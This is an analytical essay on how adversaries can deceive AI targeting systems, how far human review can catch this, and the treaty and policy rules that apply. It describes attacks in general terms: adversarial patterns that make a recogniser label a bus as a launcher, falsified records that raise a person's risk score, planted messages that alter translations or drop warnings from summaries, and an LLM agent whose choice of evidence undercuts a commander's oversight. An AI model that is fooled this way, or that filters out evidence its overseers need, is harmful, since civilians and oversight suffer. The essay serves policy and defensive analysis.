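The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had also failed without its crew knowing. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed this failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British list is more useful because it explains why the people in charge could not correct the computer's mistake.

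ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, but the proposal looks weak given that the Patriot crew had about a minute.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, and he either did not know or had forgotten that readying a launcher would make it fire. A launcher fired at once, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18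 instead, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had followed the software, because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had led the Army's study of the human causes of the incident, thought the reprimand was unfair. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces those causes to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army also drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*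 (2003).

American Patriots fired at 11 targets in that war, nine of which were real ballistic missiles. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The board still recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

### What a reviewer can and cannot see

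Some deceptions that fool a model, such as striped paint on a truck, are obvious to a person who looks, but others change something the reviewer can't check in the time available.

| Deception | What the reviewer sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Striped paint hides a truck from the recogniser | A truck with no box around it | Watching the video |
| A patch makes a car register as a military truck | A wrong label on a picture | A clear enough picture |
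| False records raise a person's risk score | A number | The records, and a second source |
| A planted message alters a translation | Fluent English | A linguist who reads the original |
| A planted message removes a warning from a summary | A normal summary | Reading all the originals |

In the last three cases, an experienced officer may do no better than a new one, because the evidence of manipulation is not on the screen. The aircraft experiments also included harder rounds in which a key feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds from their error counts, so their results provide little evidence about manipulations that reviewers cannot check.

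*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that people who cannot check a machine's number may average it with their own estimate rather than simply accept or reject it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, and a corrupted score puts it at 80 per cent. The average is 55 per cent, so if the analyst recommends a strike above 50 per cent, the manipulation has worked despite the analyst's scepticism.

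Random checks of the originals would help against repeated attacks. If linguists read 5 per cent of all intercepted messages in full, they have only a 5 per cent chance of reading any one planted message. If the enemy plants 20, the chance that they read at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The linguist would still have to recognise the message as an attack, and by then the army might already have acted on the others.

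### When an AI agent chooses the evidence

Automation bias affects how people weigh the options they are shown. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a different problem, in which software filters out some options, so the commander never sees them. Warning officers not to trust the recommendation too much does not help them find the missing options.

In April 2026 Davidovic argued that agents based on language models make this much worse. Besides comparing reports and sending sensors to look again, such an agent can decide when to ask a person, break a commander's order into smaller goals and use its memory of earlier events to judge new ones. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks the agent to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent might find that three cameras picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, and report a probable answer with its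 reasons. An enemy who foresaw this could hang blue cloth on another truck. The commander would still make the final decision, but the agent would already have selected the blue as evidence.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the missing alibi explains the mistake. Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it is part of the explanation of why a target was struck, and that signing off on evidence an agent has selected is not enough.

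One objection is that people also exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that keeps changing its goals and memory can end up too far from what its developers or commander intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent handles so much data so quickly that the supervisor would need another AI, and would then be judging whether the agents work properly rather than whether the target is right.

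The prosecutor comparison is persuasive about missing evidence, but the police officer in it is human, so the problem is not unique to AI. Commanders have always relied on staff who decide what to pass on. The difference is that a commander can question an intelligence officer, who may remember rejecting a report and why. If an agent kept a complete, searchable record of what it left out, that would weaken Davidovic's argument, though somebody would still need time to read it.

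Davidovic accepts that human checks can reduce the risks of object recognition in one-way attack drones, where the person and the software can look at the same picture. But for agents that combine intelligence, Davidovic says a person's final approval may be "little more than window-dressing", and relying on it could distract armies from measures that work better. Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic and proposes more testing and some fixed rules that the language model cannot reinterpret.

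### Can trained people and software do better together?

Supporters of human review argue that trained users with good interfaces can outperform both people and machines working alone. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* predicts that AI will increase the need for human judgement, because military problems are often ambiguous and reliable data are scarce. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps. Among Horowitz and Kahn's less confident participants, those with the most background in AI used its advice correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for those with the least.

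That is an improvement over untrained people, but it does not show that the combination beats the machine. A medical study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, tested this more directly. Doctors made more correct choices with AI help, but they disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 per cent of cases and did worse than the AI alone. Experienced doctors were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The same reluctance can kill people in war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

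The strongest argument for human review is that people and models make different mistakes. A reviewer can lower a system's average accuracy and still help against an enemy who manipulates it. Suppose software produces 1,000 correct recommendations and 10 manipulated ones, and a reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones but catches eight of the manipulated ones. The army loses 100 valid targets and avoids eight wrong strikes. That is probably worthwhile in a crowded town, but if the recommendations were warnings of incoming missiles, rejecting 100 real ones would be a disaster.

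Good review also requires more training than armies tend to provide. After 2003 the US Army taught Patriot crews to question the system and had them practise incidents like the shootdowns, but it did not make the training much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he doubted that people could reliably supervise such systems. An army could test its reviewers by planting false recommendations in exercises without warning and counting how many they reject. The test should include altered translations and missing reports, because a reviewer who catches every striped truck may still miss those.

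## Which rules already apply?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every strike, whether a person acts on a recommendation or a weapon selects the target itself. Its duties fall on states, commanders and soldiers, so nobody can escape them by blaming the software that labelled the target. Many of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with no separate rules for AI. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though the United States accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

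Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is serving a military purpose, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

Proportionality rules out an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

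Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so staff who plan a strike for three days must do more than a crew with one minute.

### A bus that the software labels as a launcher

Suppose an army's red team finds that a printed pattern can make the army's recognition software label an ordinary vehicle as a missile launcher. A commander reads the finding and keeps using the software. The enemy fixes the pattern to the roof of a town bus carrying 20 passengers. The software labels the bus a missile launcher, and the commander orders a strike that kills the passengers.

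The enemy was free to deceive the army, because the treaty permits camouflage and decoys. An empty bus in a field with the pattern on its roof would be an ordinary decoy. The trick is not perfidy either, which means faking a protected status in order to kill, injure or capture, for example by painting a launcher to look like an ambulance.

The enemy broke the law by using a bus with people in it. Each side must take constant care to spare civilians, and must protect those under its control from the dangers of war as far as feasible. If the enemy wanted to draw fire away from a real launcher, it probably also broke the ban on using civilians as shields. It is less clear that the enemy "attacked" the passengers, because the treaty defines an attack as violence against the adversary, and the commander ordered the strike. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers crimes committed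 through another person, so a prosecutor could still argue that the enemy officer committed the killing in this way.

None of this excuses the commander, because one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. But killing civilians by mistake is not always a breach. Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, which here included the red team's finding.

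Some invented numbers show why the finding matters. Suppose there are 10 launchers and 200 buses in the area. Without deception, the recogniser finds nine of the launchers and mislabels one bus, so 90 per cent of its launcher labels are right. The enemy then puts the pattern on 20 buses and it works on half of them:

9 / (9 + 1 + 10) = 45%

A commander who knows about the pattern cannot reasonably keep relying on the 90 per cent. If a drone's video would have shown passengers getting on, the commander had to have somebody look at it, and striking on the label alone breached the duty to verify. The law does not set a required percentage of certainty, and a breach is much less clear if there was no other information and the supposed launcher seemed about to fire on a city.

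Proportionality gives the passengers only limited protection. A commander who believes the vehicle is a launcher weighs the value of destroying it against the expected harm to bystanders, without counting anyone inside as a passenger. Even a careful estimate could therefore leave out all 20 people. Their protection depends mostly on somebody verifying what the vehicle is.

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to take these precautions before activating it, for example by limiting where it operates, for how long, and what kinds of target it can attack. If the enemy can make the weapon attack buses and nobody can intervene, using it in a town comes close to an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

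The commander's state would be responsible for the breach, but a criminal conviction is much less likely. The Rome Statute covers *intentionally* directing attacks against civilians, and this commander believed the target was a launcher. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for a similar crime, so a prosecutor could try to argue that ignoring the red team was reckless. Carelessness alone would not be enough, so a state can break the law without any individual having committed a war crime.

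### Legal review of a new weapon

The state should have looked for this problem before the commander received the recogniser. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The reviewers have to ask whether the army can direct the weapon at military objectives in the places where it intends to use it. A weapon can pass this review even if an enemy can fool it, since enemies can fool almost any weapon. The reviewers could have approved the recogniser for finding ships at sea and barred it from towns, or made approval conditional on a second sensor. If they accepted the supplier's accuracy figure without asking about deception, the state may have breached Article 36, whatever the commander did later.

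The treaty does not prescribe a review method, require states to publish the result or give any outside body the power to check it. A review also covers the weapon only as it was at the time, which is a problem if the system is later retrained. Specialists are still working on these questions. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on the subject, which the Australian government convened in Geneva.

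It is also uncertain whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A state can argue that a program that ranks targets is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, because the program itself doesn't destroy anything. Others can reply that software that influences what an army attacks is part of the army's *method* of warfare.

### What the Pentagon demands of its own weapons

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy whose definition of autonomous weapons appears above, adds demands that are more specific than anything in the treaty:

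- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures.
- A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator.
- Developers must test a weapon again after changes to it, including changes that result from machine learning.
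- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The second requirement applies directly to the bus example. A printed pattern is cheap and easy to use, so a recogniser that it reliably fools should not pass. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from the senior approval. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks, are also exempt from that approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive the approval in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

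The testing requirement may be weaker than it looks. DARPA's manager for SABER told bidders in 2025, more than two years after the directive's latest revision, that nobody was testing military AI in this way. The directive is also department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval. Its definitions were still under debate in July 2026, when Just Security argued for updating them without a complete overhaul.

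On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and give autonomous weapons an organisation to promote them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

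According to the memo, the new command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange". The command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, unless the Pentagon changes it. But an organisation that has to field cheap drones quickly has a strong reason to treat a long test against an adaptive adversary as an obstacle.

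### The stricter civilian rule

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs, a kind of requirement that humanitarian law lacks. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as hiring, policing or the safe running of road traffic. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them.

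Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. The Act could therefore require a vehicle detector to withstand adversarial stickers when it helps manage city traffic safely, but not when an army puts it in a munition. If a supplier sells the same detector for both uses, the Act covers the civilian use, and the army may benefit from the more robust design.

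The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the ground that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is reasonable, but international law does not yet set any standard for how well a model must resist deception. Some campaigners want to borrow from civilian law. A list of meetings from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes one in September on what weapons negotiators could learn about human control from the EU Act and South Korea's AI law.

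### The text that 128 states agreed in September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024, the group spent 30 days in formal meetings working on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The 128 member states agreed on these elements on 4 September 2026 (Italian Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

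The agreed definition covers weapons and other components that together can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the definition just before its adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as military trucks, counts as autonomous. The chair's explanation suggests that a weapon does not count as autonomous if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation.

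Ukrainian operators choose the Hornet's targets, but an officer said that the drone can also attack without an operator. If the officer is right, the Hornet could fall under the CCW definition even in a unit that never uses this function. The American directive also defines autonomy by what a weapon can do, but its category of semi-autonomous weapons makes it easier to argue that the drone's classification depends on how a unit uses it.

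*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces another consequence to a change in wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station sending data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but the paper gives a reason to doubt this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second confirm it and a third direct the strike, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. An analysis program could then count as part of an autonomous weapon because it might send data to one, and it might need an Article 36 review. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

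Besides the definition, the final text affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. It also contains measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life and others on accountability. An earlier full draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed about what control could involve:

- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
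- a ban on significant changes to the mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time
- tests that include realistic simulations, and new reviews after important modifications
- measures against automation bias

That draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. This provision best fits the bus example. If the enemy can control what the recogniser identifies as a launcher, the commander cannot reliably anticipate what the weapon will hit.

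The July 2026 version went further on testing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the version's call for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and its requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in civilian use by the time of the strike. The restriction would help in that case, but it would not protect the bus with the pattern on its roof, because the software mistakes that bus for a launcher, which is military by nature.

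According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened the text in the final negotiations. It lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The references to predictability and reliability were useful because a recogniser that an enemy can fool with a printed pattern has neither quality.

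The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records some of the chair's reasons for earlier cuts. One paragraph, on manufacturing and other matters, had set out what states "shall" do. Some delegations objected that "shall" was treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so the chair deleted the paragraph. Another change replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it.

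Neither the December draft nor the chair's later summary of the agreed text mentions an enemy who deliberately deceives the weapon. But under one of the eleven guiding principles the group had adopted in 2019, states should consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing" when they develop or acquire such weapons.

The September text is not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that even its "must" clauses reflect only duties each state already has. In Türkiye's view, human control does not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

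### Three weeks of votes and drafts

Most governments have voted to go further. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate, and the CCW decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block negotiations there even when most states support them.

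The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had proposed negotiations on a protocol, with a draft to be ready by 2028, and a clear majority backed the idea. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the last night. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

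The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, because states have a text to work from and a deadline, but any one of them can still prevent the result from becoming law.

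### Voluntary declarations and decision support

More than 50 governments have also made political commitments by endorsing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They promise to carry out legal reviews, test military AI throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support. A separate series of summits has produced similar documents, with declining support from the great powers. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed, but the United States and China did not.

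The table compares what each set of rules covers.

| Rules | Legal force | Autonomous weapons | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality, precaution | Binding | Covered | Covered, through the people who use it |
| Article 36 review | Binding on parties to the treaty | Covered | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | Exempt if exclusively military | Exempt if exclusively military |
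| CCW text of September 2026 | Not binding | Covered if capable of killing | Possibly, if it operates together with such a weapon |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Not binding | Covered | Covered |

The difference is large for software such as Maven. If the commander had chosen the bus from a ranked list on a screen and sent a piloted aircraft, the duty to verify the target would apply in full. But no binding rule in the table would expressly require anyone to have tested whether an enemy could deceive the software that made the list.

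## Should this use of AI be prohibited, regulated or left to existing law?

One argument for restricting AI in targeting is based on how an enemy can exploit it:

1. An enemy can deceive some AI components in ways that their users cannot foresee.
2. An army that cannot foresee what a weapon will attack cannot direct it lawfully.
3. Armies should therefore not let such components select or engage targets.

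The argument works for some weapons in some places, but it does not support a ban on all AI in targeting.

### Can users foresee how an enemy will deceive a model?

Experiments suggest that developers often cannot foresee or fully fix an AI system's weaknesses. Nobody foresaw the ring trick that beat the Go program KataGo, and after researchers trained KataGo against it, new adversaries won with variations of the trick. The evidence from war is much thinner, because no public proof exists that anyone has fooled an AI-guided weapon.

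However, commanders can foresee that some pattern will fool a recogniser, even if they do not know which one, so they can plan for the worst the weapon could do.

Many deceptions also pose no danger to civilians. If striped paint hides a military truck, the attacker misses a target but breaks no law. The argument depends on deceptions that cause a weapon to attack a civilian vehicle, such as a bus or a farm lorry, and nobody has publicly documented such a case in war.

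Sceptics point out that armies have always used deception. An inflatable tank can fool a human pilot as well as an AI model, and the law permits such decoys. But all copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 drone operators each see a disguised bus, and each has a 5 per cent chance of taking it for a target. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 will attack. Suppose instead that 1,000 drones carry the same model, and the disguise has a 5 per cent chance of fooling it. The average is still 50 attacks, but roughly speaking, either all the drones attack or none do. An enemy who can test disguises on a captured drone will keep trying until one works, which makes the chance that all 1,000 attack much higher than 5 per cent.

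### Does the law require an army to foresee what a weapon will hit?

The law requires this only up to a point. An artillery crew cannot predict exactly where each shell will land, but it knows how widely the shells scatter and can keep its fire away from a village. Unlike that scatter, a recogniser's error rate is something the enemy can change, so a rate measured in peacetime tests may be a poor guide to the next attack.

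An army can still limit the harm by choosing where and for how long a weapon searches. Suppose it sends 20 munitions to hunt military trucks in a ten-kilometre square that contains 200 civilian vehicles. If the recogniser mislabels 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, two are at risk. If the enemy has a pattern that makes the recogniser mistake any vehicle for a military truck, all 20 munitions could hit civilian vehicles. If the army instead sends the same munitions for half an hour over a stretch of front-line road where its drones have counted one civilian vehicle, only that vehicle is at risk, however easy the recogniser is to fool.

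The second step of the argument therefore holds for a weapon that searches among civilians, but not for one that can reach almost nothing except lawful targets. The count of civilian vehicles still has to be correct. It goes out of date quickly, which is a good reason to limit how long the weapon searches.

### Does the argument apply to all AI?

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to deceive, as the Go program KataGo shows. Capability matters less than whether the system relies on the model alone, with no independent check. An enemy can still deceive a system that has a second sensor and a reviewer with time to look, but has to fool all of them at once.

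Wood and colleagues argue against regulating "AI" as a single category, because different systems have different problems. For a weapon that controls itself only in the last part of its flight, the main concern is whether it reliably hits the right target. Software that recommends targets can make the same mistakes, but it also lets officers hand over a moral and legal decision about who might die. A swarm of drones may behave in ways that nobody can explain afterwards. Wood and colleagues add that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on the circumstances than on the system itself, which fits the example of the 20 munitions.

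One example from Wood and colleagues is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames. At 24 to 60 frames a second, that is only about four to nine hours of film, and they question whether it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little harsh because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose the frames with care. Still, the number of frames does not show how the missile would respond to deliberate deception.

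The argument therefore supports a narrower rule. Where civilians are present, an army should not rely on an AI component to choose targets unless it can catch the component's mistakes with a check that the enemy has not also deceived. The rule also covers decision-support software, because a commander who sees only the software's output cannot provide that check.

### What supporters of a ban want

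Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits on their targets, area, duration and use near civilians, and would require that a person be able to intervene.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows closely from the argument that enemies can exploit weak AI components. The ban on targeting people has a further legal basis. A tank is a military objective whatever its crew intends, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. To recognise this, software would have to interpret behaviour, often from a blurred picture. An enemy could exploit the software by learning which gesture makes the weapon hold fire and teaching that gesture to its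 fighters. Faking surrender to kill is illegal, but if it happened often, developers would be tempted to make the software ignore the gesture, and the weapon would then kill people who were really surrendering.

The ICRC also holds that it is unethical for a machine process to decide whether a person lives or dies, even if the software never makes a mistake. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, likewise objects to weapons that reduce people to data.

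Supporters of a ban can also argue that a simple prohibition is easier to keep than a set of limits. Commanders who are losing a battle may stretch a time limit from 30 minutes to three hours, but they would find it harder to claim that a weapon built to hunt people is doing something else. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, as warning that armies already use the technology, including "AI in the targeting cycle", and that delay puts civilians at risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), seven countries led the push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

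The main difficulty with banning unpredictable weapons is deciding how much unpredictability is too much. Without an agreed test, a manufacturer can call its weapon predictable and nobody can show otherwise. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, but it would not cover a drone that targets trucks and kills their drivers. It would also not cover software like Lavender, which is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer approves each name.

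### What regulation would add

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, reject both a blanket ban and the view that existing policies are enough. They argue that regulators should look at how a system behaves instead of whether it carries a label such as "fully autonomous". Under their proposal, a military system needs extra oversight if it meets both of these conditions:

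- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The test is meant to avoid definitions that are too broad or too narrow. Critics of the American definition of an autonomous weapon say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a much narrower proposal, which would leave out almost everything armies now use because it covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention.

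Their own test covers both the truck-hunting drone and Lavender, an advantage over rules limited to autonomous weapons. But it may also cover a translation program whose output ends up in a target file, and it leaves out weapons that follow fixed rules. They consider these older weapons predictable, but the Patriot's crew did not foresee that its fixed rules would classify a British Tornado as a missile. A regulator concerned about unforeseen behaviour would have reason to include such weapons too.

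Existing policies are often vague about how to apply their principles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Directive 3000.09 calls for new reviews after model updates but does not define a "substantial" update or specify how often developers should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. This matters for drones whose software changes every few weeks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think British guidance from 2024 is better because it proposes outside audits, certificates for operators and some prohibited uses, but it is not binding either.

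A regulation based on exploitability could include:

- **Limits on use.** The commander sets the type of target, the area and the duration, using the worst case under deception as well as the average error rate.
- **Robustness tests.** A red team tries to make the system attack civilian objects, and repeats the tests after important updates.
- **Incident reports.** The army records which strikes used AI, what the software recommended and what the weapon hit.
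- **Rules for decision support.** An analyst must have independent evidence for each target and enough time to examine it.

Incident reports would be especially useful, because nobody can currently compare strikes with and without AI. Even a confidential record would let one unit warn others about a deception. The record would probably need to include near misses, since an analyst who rejects a manipulated target has found a weakness without harm to civilians.

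Testing alone would not be enough, because an enemy can look for a trick the testers missed. The limits on area and duration restrict the damage if the enemy finds one, whereas certification before purchase mainly reduces the chance of failure.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, even under human oversight, and from giving battlefield orders to soldiers. They worry that people trust fluent systems too much and may hesitate to challenge a bad order. An enemy who could plant text in what such a system reads might then influence a whole unit without directly deceiving any soldier.

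### Why the United States and Russia prefer existing law

American delegations have argued in the UN talks since 2018 that automation can reduce harm to civilians, for example through better information about who is near a target or munitions that deactivate themselves. They see a ban as premature because it would stop these improvements. The law of war already applies to every weapon, and states can develop voluntary standards as they learn what the technology does. The political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 follows this approach.

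Russia also considers existing law sufficient, but puts more weight on each state's freedom to decide how it controls its weapons. Russian delegations have objected to terms such as "meaningful human control", which they regard as vague and political, and maintain that control need not mean direct control by an operator. Russia has not endorsed the American declaration, so it has made fewer voluntary commitments.

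The disagreement is partly about whether existing law has a gap. Løvold reports that under a draft at the November conference, a new protocol would mainly have served to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended without settling whether a future instrument will be binding. Supporters of existing law are right that it already forbids attacks on civilians, and that a state willing to ignore this duty may ignore a new treaty too. But the duty to verify a target does not specify how well a developer's target-recognition system must resist deception, and reviewing a strike in court afterwards does not prevent the deaths it caused.

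The claim that AI reduces harm is harder to assess, because it depends on how often the enemy deceives the software. Soldiers make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with what an army would do without AI. Suppose that without it, 5 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target. With AI, the figure is 2 per cent normally and 20 per cent when the enemy tries a deception. If the enemy does so in a share *q* of strikes, AI is better when:

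2 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* < 5

This holds if *q* is below one in six. If an independent check reduces the error rate under deception from 20 to 8 per cent, AI is better as long as *q* is below one in two. These figures are invented, since armies have not published real ones, but they show that a state can believe AI saves civilians and still have a good reason to support rules that require independent checks.

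### Can anyone verify limits on software, and would rivals keep them?

Compliance with any of these proposals would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile launchers but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval before attacking. A unit could switch off the drone's ability to attack without approval for the inspection and switch it back on afterwards. Examining the model would not prove compliance either, because the army could load a different version the next day.

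Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a standing international forum to develop and update testing standards, which they consider more flexible than a treaty. Membership would be voluntary, and each government would use its own staff to test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal their designs. This makes it easier for states to join, but it also leaves each government to judge its own weapons. The researchers say the forum could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they do not explain how auditors could do this without access to secret systems.

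Limits on use are easier to check from outside than limits on software. If a state promises to use autonomous drones only within five kilometres of the front, wreckage in a town 40 kilometres away is evidence of a breach, though investigators would still have to show that no operator chose the target. Secure logs could help if the army agreed to release them after a disputed strike. Some weapons treaties work without inspections. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is one example, and no army openly uses them in battle. But blinding lasers were never very useful, so armies had less to lose by giving them up than they would with drones that can find targets by themselves.

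A state that limits its own use of autonomous weapons may therefore give an advantage to a rival that does not. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio links, so a drone that needs an operator until it strikes may fail where an autonomous one succeeds. A state that gave up all autonomy in weapons would lose an important defence against jamming. It would lose much less by giving up only autonomous attacks in towns, especially if the enemy could trick the weapon into wasting its munitions on the wrong targets.

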